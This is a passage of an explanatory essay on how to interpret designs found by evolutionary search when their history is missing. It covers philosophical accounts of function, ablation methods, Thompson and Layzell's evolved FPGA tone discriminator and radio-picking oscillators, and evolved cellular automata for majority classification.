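# Interpreting designs produced by search without knowledge of their history

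## What a searched design is, and what it means to find its function

An engineer designing a circuit or a program normally starts with what it has to do, divides that job into smaller ones and builds a part for each. A computer can also produce designs without such a plan. It makes random changes to candidate designs, scores the results, keeps the better ones and changes those again, often over thousands of rounds. Evolutionary algorithms, which take this scheme from biology, are the best-known example. People have used them and related methods to produce electronic circuits, robot controllers, neural networks and computer programs. Many of these designs work well, but because no person planned them, there may be nobody who knows why a particular wire or line of code is there.

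A search runs so many trials that each one has to be short, but the finished design may have to run for years, on inputs or hardware that were not in any trial. Somebody who wants to trust it, repair it or learn a technique from it has to work out what its parts do, often from the finished design alone.

### The search loop

"Search" here means a procedure that changes candidate designs without foresight, scores them and keeps the better ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, describes the ingredients of this procedure as replication, variation and selection. The computer copies a data structure, changes the copy at random, and breeds from the copies that score best. The score comes from a fitness function, a rule that turns a candidate's performance into a number. For a legged robot,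 the score might be the distance it walks before falling.

A smaller example is a search for a program that doubles a number. The genotype (the string that the search alters and the computer turns into the design) has three symbols: x or 1, then a plus, minus or times sign, then x or 1 again. The fitness function runs the program on the inputs 0 and 2, where the right answers are 0 and 4, and adds up the errors.

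The search starts from x + 1, which returns 1 and 3, for a total error of 2. It copies this expression and changes one symbol at random. The copy x − 1 has an error of 4, so the search discards it. The copy x × 1 returns 0 and 2, which also gives an error of 2. The search keeps it, as many searches do when a copy is no worse than its parent. One more change gives x × x, which returns 0 and 4. The error is now zero, so the search stops.

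The search has found a program that squares its input, so it returns 9 for the input 3, where the engineer wanted 6. The correct program, x + x, was a single change away from the starting point and has the same score, so luck determines which of the two the search finds.

Only twelve programs fit this format, and anyone can read them all. Nobody can read every possible program when the genotype has thousands of symbols. The search scores programs by their outputs, so any arrangement with good outputs passes, however odd it is inside. Changes that made no difference stay in, and later changes build on them. Reading the code of the search itself doesn't help much either because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them.

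### What the analyst has and what is missing

The search history is the record of ancestors, intermediate designs, scores and conditions that led to the final design. People who say it is missing can mean quite different things.

The fitness function often survives, in a paper or in the source code, and whoever has it at least knows which performance needs explaining. (Some experiments never had one. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that simply compete for processor time and storage, and the ones that copy themselves persist.)

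The conditions of testing are easier to lose, and the loss can be worse. In an experiment from the same collection, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reshuffled the edible and poisonous objects every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. Networks with almost no connections scored very well, although they ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could eat and not eat by turns, reversing its most recent reward, regardless of what the object looked like. To an analyst who had the network and its fitness function but didn't know the order of presentation, the network would seem to recognise poison without perceiving it.

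With a record of a design's ancestors, an analyst could look up which change introduced a part and what happened to the score. But the record takes up storage and has no obvious use once the search has succeeded.

A designer's intention is missing in a different way, because nobody ever had one for the parts. The engineer wanted a doubling program, but nobody intended the second x in x × x to do anything. With an ordinary machine, we can at least imagine asking the designer what a part is for. Here there is nobody to ask, so we first have to say what "function" means.

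### Two meanings of "function"

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over what it means to say that the heart's function is to pump blood. Two of their answers matter for searched designs.

Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that functions belong to explanations of what a system can do now. A part has the causal-role function of doing F in a system, relative to an account of how the system does G, if the part can do F in that system and the account is a good one that explains G partly by that fact. The heart pumps and also thumps, but pumping counts as a function because it helps explain how the circulation carries food and oxygen around the body.

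Cummins argues that functional analyses differ in how much they explain. An analysis explains more when the capacities of the parts are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, so that the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. One can also analyse the body's "circulatory noise" and give the heart's thumping a role in it, but this explains little by that standard because it only breaks a noise into smaller noises. From the start, Cummins also considered cases without a known designer, including brains and devices that archaeologists dig up.

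The other notion, selected-effect function, defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright's 1973 paper "Functions" proposed, roughly, that the function of a thing is the consequence of it that explains why it is there. In biology, according to Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects*, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) holds that an item has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and if it exists partly because they did. (She adds a clause for things made by a device that has a function of its own, which is how the doubling program as a whole could inherit the engineer's purpose.) Selected-effect function allows for failure, which the causal-role notion handles badly, so a can opener that is too defective to work still has the function of opening cans.

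Searched designs fit the second notion literally, since their parts are copies of parts in earlier candidates, which were copied because of their scores. The two notions can give different answers for the same part. Suppose the doubling search can also add a second formula, after which the program returns the larger of the two results. The search reaches x + x first and then adds x × x. This changes nothing on the test inputs 0 and 2, so the search keeps it. If the program is then run only on numbers above 2, where the square is always larger, the squaring formula determines every output. It then has a large causal role but no selected effect, because it never made a difference to any score.

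The search could instead find x × x first and add x + x later. The finished program would do the same thing and could be written in exactly the same symbols, but selection would have favoured the squaring formula, and the doubling formula would be the passenger. Inspecting the finished program therefore cannot show which history produced it.

Millikan makes the same point by imagining that random motion has just produced a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person. The double's heart pumps, but on her definition pumping is not its proper function, because the heart has no history. She doesn't consider this a serious problem. In the actual world, she thinks, anything so intricate has the right sort of past, so present capacities are a reliable sign that a thing has some proper function. That may be right, but in the doubling program, present capacities still don't settle which formula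 the search selected for.

Anyone who has the object and can run it and tamper with it can therefore find the causal roles of its parts. Selected effects are facts about the past, so the object provides at best indirect evidence of them. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* accepts Cummins's main point, that functional analysis explains present capacities, but objects that he went too far in denying that history is relevant to function at all. The objection has some force for searched designs, because "why is this part here?" is a legitimate question with a true answer, even when the answer is lost.

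### Asking what a thing would be good for

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, the philosopher Dennett (1990) proposed interpreting an artefact without its maker by asking what it would be good for. In 1900, divers found the Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from ancient Greece, in a shipwreck with no instructions. People can argue that it was a planetarium because the periods of its wheels would have made it an accurate one by the astronomy of its time. The method can also rule out functions. If an object would make a plainly inferior cherry-pitter, that is evidence that it isn't one.

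Dennett extends the method to evolved organisms, and he goes further than most people would. Attributions of function become more reliable, he claims, when the interpreter ignores the research-and-development record, because an inventor is only one more user of the thing and uses change. (Others hold the record of a search to be indispensable.)

The standard objection predates the proposal and comes from the biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979). In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, they start with the spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made to hold them. But setting a dome on rounded arches creates the spaces whether or not the builder wants them. Gould and Lewontin argue that some features of organisms are by-products in this sense, while others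 became fixed by chance or came along with a change that selection favoured for a different reason. The squaring formula in the first history above is a case of this sort.

Gould and Lewontin's sharper complaint is about testing. One researcher placed a stuffed male near bluebird nests on three occasions, saw the returning males grow less aggressive each time, and explained this by the lower risk of being cuckolded once the eggs were laid. But the males might have learned that the stuffed bird was a dummy. The researcher could have checked this by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not. Dennett grants that a plausible story is not proof, but replies that it has other implications, which may or may not turn out to be false. If they all hold, the biologist has learned very little, but if one fails, he can look for what the story left out. Gould and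 Lewontin had already observed that when a story fails, biologists tend to replace it with another story about purpose, without considering that the trait might have none.

This dispute is easier to settle for a searched design than for tyrannosaurs, because the analyst can usually remove the part and run the design again. It seems sensible to use Dennett's question to produce hypotheses, and to consider "by-product" as an alternative to each of them.

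His question has another weakness here. It needs a task for the thing to be good at, and the obvious candidate, the one the engineer had in mind, may be wrong because selection acts on the score. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, he wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored them on average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some of them with a somersault to gain extra distance. They make no sense as walkers but are rather good at turning height into speed within ten seconds. In a later experiment by Peter Krcah, very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times better than before. The scores didn't show how they moved, so he had to watch them to see that they were toppling head first and swinging their feet into the air.

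### Taking parts out

All of this assumes that the design has parts with functions. Human engineers cope with complexity by dividing a design's work among such parts. Herbert Simon's 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity" calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Over short periods, each subsystem then behaves almost as if it were alone, so an analyst can study them one at a time.

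Simon expected evolved things to be built from stable subassemblies too. He compares two watchmakers who are constantly interrupted. The one who builds in subassemblies loses a few minutes' work each time, while the other loses the whole unfinished watch. This argument may not carry over to a computer search, which copies each candidate whole and still has the parent when a change fails. The search doesn't penalise a component that does three jobs, or a job spread across twenty components, as long as the score holds up. Gould and Lewontin warn against the same assumption of separable parts in anatomy. The human chin arises where two growth fields in the jaw meet, and people who treated it as a unit with its own purpose misread its origin.

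The basic tool for finding a part's function is ablation, which means removing or disabling the part and seeing what changes. Neuroscientists call the result a lesion. If the analyst can't remove a part cleanly, a similar method is clamping, which fixes the part's output at a constant value. The choice of constant can change the result. In the program that returns the larger of x + x and x × x, clamping the squaring formula at 0 leaves both test answers correct. Clamping it at 10 makes the program return 10 on both test inputs, but the constant causes those errors, so they aren't evidence about what squaring does.

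A neutral part is one whose removal leaves the measured performance unchanged. Such a part may still do something. In the same program, the error on the test inputs stays at zero if either x × x or x + x is removed, but it rises to 4 if both are removed and the program returns 0. The two formulas are redundant, so removing one has no effect on the error while the other remains. Cummins made this point with the example of a person's left kidney, which cleans the blood even though the right one would normally suffice.

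Removing parts two at a time catches redundancy between two parts, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Fifty parts make 1,225 pairs and about a thousand trillion subsets. The results also depend on the inputs. At x = 3 the squaring formula is no longer neutral, because removing it changes the answer from 9 to 6.

An interpreter also has to choose what to count as a part. The same circuit can be described as transistors, logic gates or steps in an algorithm, and each is a level of description. Lehman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a copper atom at the tip of a statue's nose, whose position is easier to understand through history and politics than through physics. In *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, Craver ties a part's causal role to its place in the spatial, temporal and hierarchical organisation of a mechanism.

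A higher-level description is shorter because it leaves things out. In Cummins's example, the symbols in a wiring diagram stand for any physical object with the right capacity. That is harmless if the design depends on nothing else about the object. But a design found by search on real hardware may depend on other physical properties, as did the tone discriminator that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in the 1990s.

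### Four tests of an interpretation

Suppose an analyst has an account of how a searched design works. Since a plausible story is cheap, the account should risk something.

An account of a design's function should predict the design's behaviour on new inputs where rival accounts disagree. "It doubles" and "it squares" both predict 0 and 4 on the inputs 0 and 2, so more runs on those inputs would not help to choose between them. A single run on 3 would, because doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9.

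The account should also predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. The prediction should be specific enough that few wrong accounts would also make it, such as "Without this formula, the answers for inputs above 2 will fall from the input's square to its double." "Performance will get worse" is a weak prediction, since breaking almost anything in a working device makes it worse.

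In the rebuild test, the analyst builds a new, simpler system from the explanation alone and compares its performance with the original's. If the new system does as well, the explained mechanism is sufficient for the job, but the original may work differently. Cummins notes in another context that artificial pumps keep blood moving, but a successful pump does not prove that the heart is built the same way. If the rebuilt system makes the same mistakes as the original on the same inputs, that is better evidence than an equal score that the two work the same way.

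Lastly, the account should let the analyst predict how the design will perform when the task changes, or work out which part to alter so that it copes. For example, if the food-and-poison networks had learned to recognise poison, shuffling the order of the objects would do them little harm, but if they merely alternate, their performance should fall to the level of guessing.

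## Thompson's evolved tone discriminator

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that tells two audio tones apart. The search tested each candidate on a real chip, and Thompson dropped the rules that engineers follow to keep circuits predictable. He and a colleague eventually explained most of how the circuit works, although people often cite it as one that nobody understands. They never identified the physical effect the circuit uses to measure time, but they narrowed down where that effect acts.

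### The experiment

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing new settings into the chip's memory. Each cell connects to its four neighbours. It can compute any logical function of two inputs, or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal selects which of two others passes through. It can also carry a signal straight across from one neighbour to another.

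The search was limited to a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 grid. Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) that the genotype was the 1,800 bits that configure this corner, 18 for each cell. No setting of these bits can damage the chip, so the search could try any configuration.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to get through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not tell the tones apart.

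The search started from 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents that it picked by rank, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. It recombined parents with a probability of 0.7 and made 2.7 mutations per string on average. To score a string, the computer configured the chip with it and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the reading for burst $t$, $S_1$ the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts, the fitness was

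$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

with $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$.

The formula rewards a large difference between the average outputs for the two tones. Because it takes the absolute value, either tone can produce the high output. The unequal constants correct a measurement problem. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for both tones, so it should score zero, but the integrator's readings for the two tones differed slightly. With equal constants, the search got permanently stuck on these circuits. Thompson had also tried scoring only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, but that failed. He stresses that the score has to register very small improvements.

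After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 1,100, it held an almost perfect 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. Later generations lost this partial solution and for a long time produced waveforms that would look, in Thompson's words, "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks, most of it spent playing five seconds of tones to each candidate.

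The absurd waveforms are a reason to be cautious about reading the circuit as a logic diagram. A logic gate is an amplifier with so much gain that its output normally settles fully high or fully low. Digital designers use a clock, or some other form of coordination, to give each gate time to settle before its inputs change again. Without that coordination, the chip is an analogue device, and the logic diagram may not predict what it does.

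### Finding the cells that matter

The final circuit is full of feedback paths and has no visible modules. Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output pin. He counted all of a cell's inputs as relevant, even those its logical function doesn't use, because nobody knew how cells in unclocked feedback loops would behave. Only about half of the cells and wires had a route to the output.

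A cell can have a route to the output and still do nothing useful, so Thompson next tried clamping cells to fixed values. He could leave each of the hundred cells alone, clamp it at 0 or clamp it at 1, which makes about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. He wrote a program to search them. It clamped a random cell at a random value, measured the fitness, and released the cell if the fitness had dropped. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell.

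Because the clamps accumulate, this procedure handles redundancy better than removing parts one at a time. Once the program has clamped one of two redundant cells, it has to leave the other unclamped. But the result depends on which cells and constants the program happens to try first, so Thompson ran it several times in case a single run missed a larger set of cells that could be clamped.

The program also had trouble detecting weak effects. Clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner lowered the fitness by less than the measurement noise, even though the program tested for longer than the original search had. The program therefore kept those clamps, and once it had clamped them all, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to settle such cases by hand. A clamp might cause only an occasional spike, so whether a part of the circuit counted as neutral depended on how long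 he watched it, and he watched an oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp.

By Thompson's count, the circuit does its job with just 32 cells. He couldn't clamp a few cells, shaded grey in his diagram, without hurting the circuit's performance, even though path tracing had found no connection through which they could influence the output. He suspected a very local interaction with neighbouring components, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

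The grey cells are the circuit's most famous feature. Thompson tested them by clamping their outputs to fixed values while leaving the power on. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either adding some unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its switch when the tone changed. Two working connections pass through the grey cell at the bottom right. Clamping that cell's function unit degraded the circuit severely, although no neighbour takes an input from the unit. Retellings tend to exaggerate these results. One popular version has 37 gates, five of them unconnected, and claims that the circuit stops working if those five lose power, but Thompson's paper describes no such test. Layzell's *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998) calls the unconnected cells "essential to the circuit's operation", which fits the bottom-right cell much better than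 the others.

The circuit performed worse away from the patch of silicon on which it evolved, but it did not simply fail. Thompson loaded the whole final population into a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. On a second chip of the same model, the circuit performed worse than on the first.

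Temperature had a more informative effect. At about 31 °C, a typical temperature during the run, the output was a steady 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any input below 1.6 kHz, and it flickered between those frequencies. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Heat moved the whole changeover to higher frequencies and cold moved it to lower ones, until one of the two tones no longer gave a perfectly steady output. A digital circuit usually behaves the same at every temperature until it abruptly fails. The gradual shift therefore suggests that the circuit measures time by some physical property of the silicon that varies with temperature, but it doesn't show which one, because resistance, capacitance and signal delay all vary with temperature.

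### The silent pulse

Thompson and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, published a much deeper analysis in 1999. They had to consider whether fast signals were circulating in the feedback loops and somehow keeping time. A precedent was a slow oscillator that Thompson had evolved in a simulation of the same kind of chip. Layzell reports that its slow rhythm came from two fast oscillations of nearly the same frequency, which drifted in and out of step.

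Thompson and Layzell began by drawing the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. They knew this might be wrong, but the output only switched between fully high and fully low, so some of the circuit might make sense in digital terms. They divided the drawing into three parts, A, B and C, with the output coming from C.

Parts A and B contain feedback loops that break the rules of digital design. They also contain many gates where a single input can determine the output. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of the other input. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of these gates stops the feedback in every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts reach fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low.

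Part C is built around a multiplexer. While B is static, this multiplexer selects its own output, which returns after a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. Such a loop can oscillate, at least briefly, but its most stable behaviour is to hold a constant value.

They had also noticed that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low, so they tried single pulses, which the search had never used. The circuit responded correctly to these too. A short pulse sends the output high and a long one sends it low, and the output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the gaps between pulses doesn't matter, as long as the input is low for at least 200 nanoseconds on either side of a pulse. The circuit therefore measures how long its input stays high, which is 500 microseconds in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone.

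This is very strange because even the shorter of these pulses lasts 2,500 times longer than A and B need to become static. If the logic diagram is right, the circuit does nothing for almost the entire pulse, and then within 200 nanoseconds its output correctly indicates how long the pulse was.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they looked for hidden activity. Chips of this type draw power mainly when their internal voltages change, and during a pulse the power consumption fell back to its idle level. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to an external pin. This sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they were able to observe at least one signal from each feedback loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity during the pulse.

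Glitches too brief to show up at an external pin were still possible. To check for them, the researchers designed a small detector that fitted into two of the chip's own cells. Any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have triggered it, but nothing did. Each of these methods could have missed something on its own. A probe can disturb what it measures, for instance, whereas measuring the chip's power consumption requires no extra wiring inside the circuit. But the methods all agree with each other and with the logic diagram, so the circuit's inactivity during the input pulse is about as well established as anything in this case.

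### Two failed copies and an ancestor

The logic diagram and the time delays don't seem to be the whole explanation, because two attempts to reproduce the circuit from them failed. Thompson and Layzell first simulated the circuit, varying the delays and the stray capacitances over a wide range, but the simulation never discriminated the tones. They then built the circuit out of separate multiplexer chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but this didn't work either.

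A failed copy is normally weak evidence, because the builder may have made a mistake. These two were more useful because they reproduced part of the chip's behaviour. The simulation became static within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, as the chip did, and the version made of separate chips showed no activity during a pulse. But neither copy showed any sign of being affected by the pulse's length. This points to some property of the FPGA that the diagram omits.

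The search history survived in this case because Thompson had saved data during the run. He and Layzell went back to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stays low during a pulse, then oscillates for a long time at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. The circuit's immediate predecessor oscillates at the lower frequency whatever the pulse.

The two circuits have identical logic diagrams. The mutations that separate them changed things such as the source of an input that a cell doesn't use, yet they first made the circuit sensitive to frequency. Since they also left the feedback loops unchanged, they are further evidence against circulating glitches.

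The ancestor is easier to understand than the final circuit because its output shows the oscillation. The final circuit's output is steady, but Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations at points inside part A.

### What they explained and what they could not

In their account, the gates are static while the input is high, but some hidden state in the chip comes to depend on how long the pulse has lasted. When the input falls, the loops in part A start up again and oscillate in one of two ways, depending on that state. Parts B and C use the difference, which appears in the first 100 nanoseconds, to set the output high or low. The loop in C then holds the output steady while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating.

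Thompson and Layzell understood well how B and C turn the oscillations into a steady output, and could reproduce it in simulation. This mechanism depends heavily on how long signals take to travel from A to B and C. That dependence also accounts for the influence of the grey cells, all of which lie on or right next to the paths of these signals. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in the simulation, the effects were similar to those of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. It seems that the grey cells fine-tune a few sensitive delays, which would explain why clamping most of them makes the output only a little less reliable. It is still unclear how a cell with no connection to a signal path alters its delay. Thompson suggested the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but neither has been confirmed.

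No one knows what stores the length of the pulse. Thompson and Layzell ruled out any circuit activity, including glitches and the drifting pair of oscillations from Thompson's earlier circuit. They also ruled out slow self-heating of the chip and metastability, in which a gate stays between 0 and 1 for a while. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Three years later, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell still described the mechanism only as "possibly parasitic capacitance".

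In Cummins's terms, they knew the causal role of the missing piece quite precisely. It has to retain the length of the pulse while every gate is static, and set the starting state of part A when the pulse ends. But they couldn't identify what in the chip physically plays that role.

For some purposes this hardly matters. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the circuit will still work after a month of continuous use. She can't tell from the search, because it tested each candidate for only five seconds, and some feedback circuits run normally for a long time before their own dynamics abruptly change their behaviour. But Thompson and Layzell had shown that every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates into the same stable logic state, which happens a thousand times a second with a 1 kHz tone. This prevents faults that need many cycles to build up in the loops, so they concluded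 that long-term misbehaviour of this sort was highly unlikely.

The argument concerns only the circuit's logic states, and the pulse length is stored in something else, so the argument does not provide a general guarantee.

The circuit responds correctly to closely spaced pulses, which suggests that little carries over from one pulse to the next. Ageing or a warm room could still shift the timing, as heat from Thompson's light bulb did.

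### An oscillator that picked up radio

Layzell complained in his 1998 report that test equipment cannot reach the inside of an FPGA. To get around this, he designed the Evolvable Motherboard, a circuit board with a matrix of electronic switches that can connect plug-in components in any combination. In the experiment that Bird and Layzell describe, the goal was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the fitness function also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise.

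Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well.

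A radio receiver needs an aerial, and this one also needed an input that drew almost no current. Bird and Layzell identified the aerial as the copper tracks on the board, which led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. They also found that the output voltage of one of these circuits rose when somebody held a hand near it and fell again if that person was earthed. This confirms that the input was extremely sensitive, though it doesn't by itself show where the signal came from.

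Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that "probably one sudden key mutation" enabled the circuit to pick up radio signals. No one can confirm that guess by examining the finished circuit.

The same equipment produced other cases in which an essential part was outside the circuit. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with, because they depended on current flowing through it to ground. He confirmed this by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked. Some of the oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading a circuit onto the board revived it, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that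 this order left behind an electrical charge the circuit needed, which an analyst who had only the final switch settings would have no reason to consider.

Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, and a simulation that included the expected stray capacitances didn't oscillate at all. Researchers could access the transistors on the board, but they couldn't probe inside the switches, which were themselves integrated circuits.

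### Later chips

Work of this kind on FPGAs largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Other manufacturers kept the format of their configuration files secret, so researchers could no longer let a search write them directly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used the Lattice iCE40, a cheap chip whose format others had reverse-engineered. They gave the search 96 logic blocks and no clock, and evolved a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate.

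They then loaded the result onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. This is a much worse result than Thompson's, so the popular story of a circuit that fails on any other chip describes their circuit better than his. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. Whitley and colleagues did not work out the mechanism. In March 2021 they were still trying to recreate the tone discriminator, which takes far longer to evolve. A successful repeat could show whether the hidden timing effect is peculiar to the XC6216.

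Search has also produced wireless chips with strange layouts. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that designers of the metal structures on such chips usually start from familiar elements and adjust them. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and its collaborators worked without these templates. In a *Nature Communications* paper from December 2024, they combined an evolutionary algorithm with a neural network that predicts the electromagnetic behaviour of a layout. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta comparing one amplifier to a QR code. In the Princeton announcement, which Wireless Design Online (2025) reprinted, he says, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

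That comment, from a press release, describes a different problem from the one Thompson and Layzell had. No model of the tone discriminator reproduced its behaviour. The Princeton group had a model that predicted the behaviour of its layouts well enough for the fabricated chips to work. But people have no way to divide such a layout into parts with separate functions, and it may not have such parts.

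Newer designs may be even harder to understand by eye. According to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), the earlier Princeton work used a single layer of metal, while a University of Southern California search method that needs no training data spreads its structures over several layers.

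## Cellular automata evolved to judge a majority

Thompson and Layzell could not complete their explanation because they could not observe something inside the chip. With a cellular automaton, anyone who runs it can see its complete state at every step. It is a row of cells in a computer's memory, each black or white, which all update their colours together according to a fixed rule. In the 1990s, a group based at the Santa Fe Institute evolved automata to solve a problem that no cell can solve alone, and then worked out how the best ones do it.

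### The task

In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das use a ring of 149 cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and on the colours of the three nearest cells on either side. These seven cells can form $2^7 = 128$ patterns of black and white, so the rule is a table that gives the next colour for each of the 128 patterns. Every cell uses the same table. The genotype is this table written as 128 bits, with 1 for black and 0 for white, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible tables.

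The ring starts with a random arrangement of colours. If more than half of the cells are black, the whole ring must turn black within 298 steps and stay black. Otherwise it must turn white. An ordinary program would count the cells. But each cell in the automaton is connected to only six others and stores only its current colour, and no central part collects the results.

The obvious rule, which gives each cell the majority colour among the seven in its neighbourhood, scored zero when Crutchfield and colleagues measured it on 10,000 random starts. Within a few steps, the ring settles into solid blocks of black and white. The blocks then stay fixed because nothing at the boundary between two blocks shows which is larger. To do better, an automaton has to move information much farther than seven cells.

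Mathematicians have proved that no rule of this kind classifies every start correctly on rings of every size. Fukś got perfect answers by running one simple rule and then another, but something outside the ring has to count the steps and switch the rules. The best rule that Crutchfield and colleagues report classifies about 86% of difficult starts correctly on a ring of 149 cells.

### Three hundred searches

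The search kept a population of 100 rules for 100 generations. In each generation, it ran every rule on 100 new random starts. A rule's fitness was the fraction of starts it got right, with no credit for a ring that ended mostly the right colour. The search copied the best 20 rules unchanged and bred the other 80 by crossing random pairs of those 20. It then flipped each bit of the offspring with a probability of 0.016, which changed about two bits per rule on average.

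The starts in these trials ranged evenly from almost all white to almost all black, so many of them had an obvious majority. For the final tests, the researchers made each cell black or white at random with equal odds, which gives nearly even splits, and these are the hardest to judge. They call the score on 10,000 such starts the performance, and the search never had access to it.

In 300 runs, the search found three strategies. The table shows how well typical rules performed on the original ring and on two larger ones.

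| Strategy | Runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block-expanding | 280 | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Particle (first rule) | 9 in all | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Particle (second rule) | | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

A default rule turns almost every ring the same colour, so it is right half the time. A block-expanding rule also has a default colour, say black. But if the starting pattern contains a run of about eight white cells, the rule spreads that run until the whole ring is white. This works fairly well because long white runs are more common when white is in the majority.

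If that account of block expansion is right, performance should fall towards one half on larger rings, and it does. A longer ring has more places where eight white cells can occur together by chance, even when most cells are black, so a white run is weaker evidence that most cells are white.

Block-expanding rules typically had a fitness of about 0.9 in the search but scored only about 0.6 on difficult starts. The easy starts hid most of this weakness, which may be one reason 280 of the runs got no further.

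The particle rules keep their accuracy much better on larger rings, so they can't depend on the same clue. Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield first described them in *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*. Nobody can see how the rules work by reading their 128 bits. Crutchfield and colleagues compare this to studying a pocket calculator's square-root function through the equations of motion of the electrons in its circuits. The researchers needed a higher-level description and had a procedure for finding one.

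### From cells to particles

The procedure comes from computational mechanics, a framework that Crutchfield had developed with James Hanson for finding the structures in which a system stores and processes information. It starts from a space-time diagram, in which each row of pixels shows the ring at one step and time runs down the page.

The analyst first looks for patterns that fill large areas of the diagram. With the first particle rule in the table, solid white, solid black and a checkerboard cover nearly everything after about a dozen steps.

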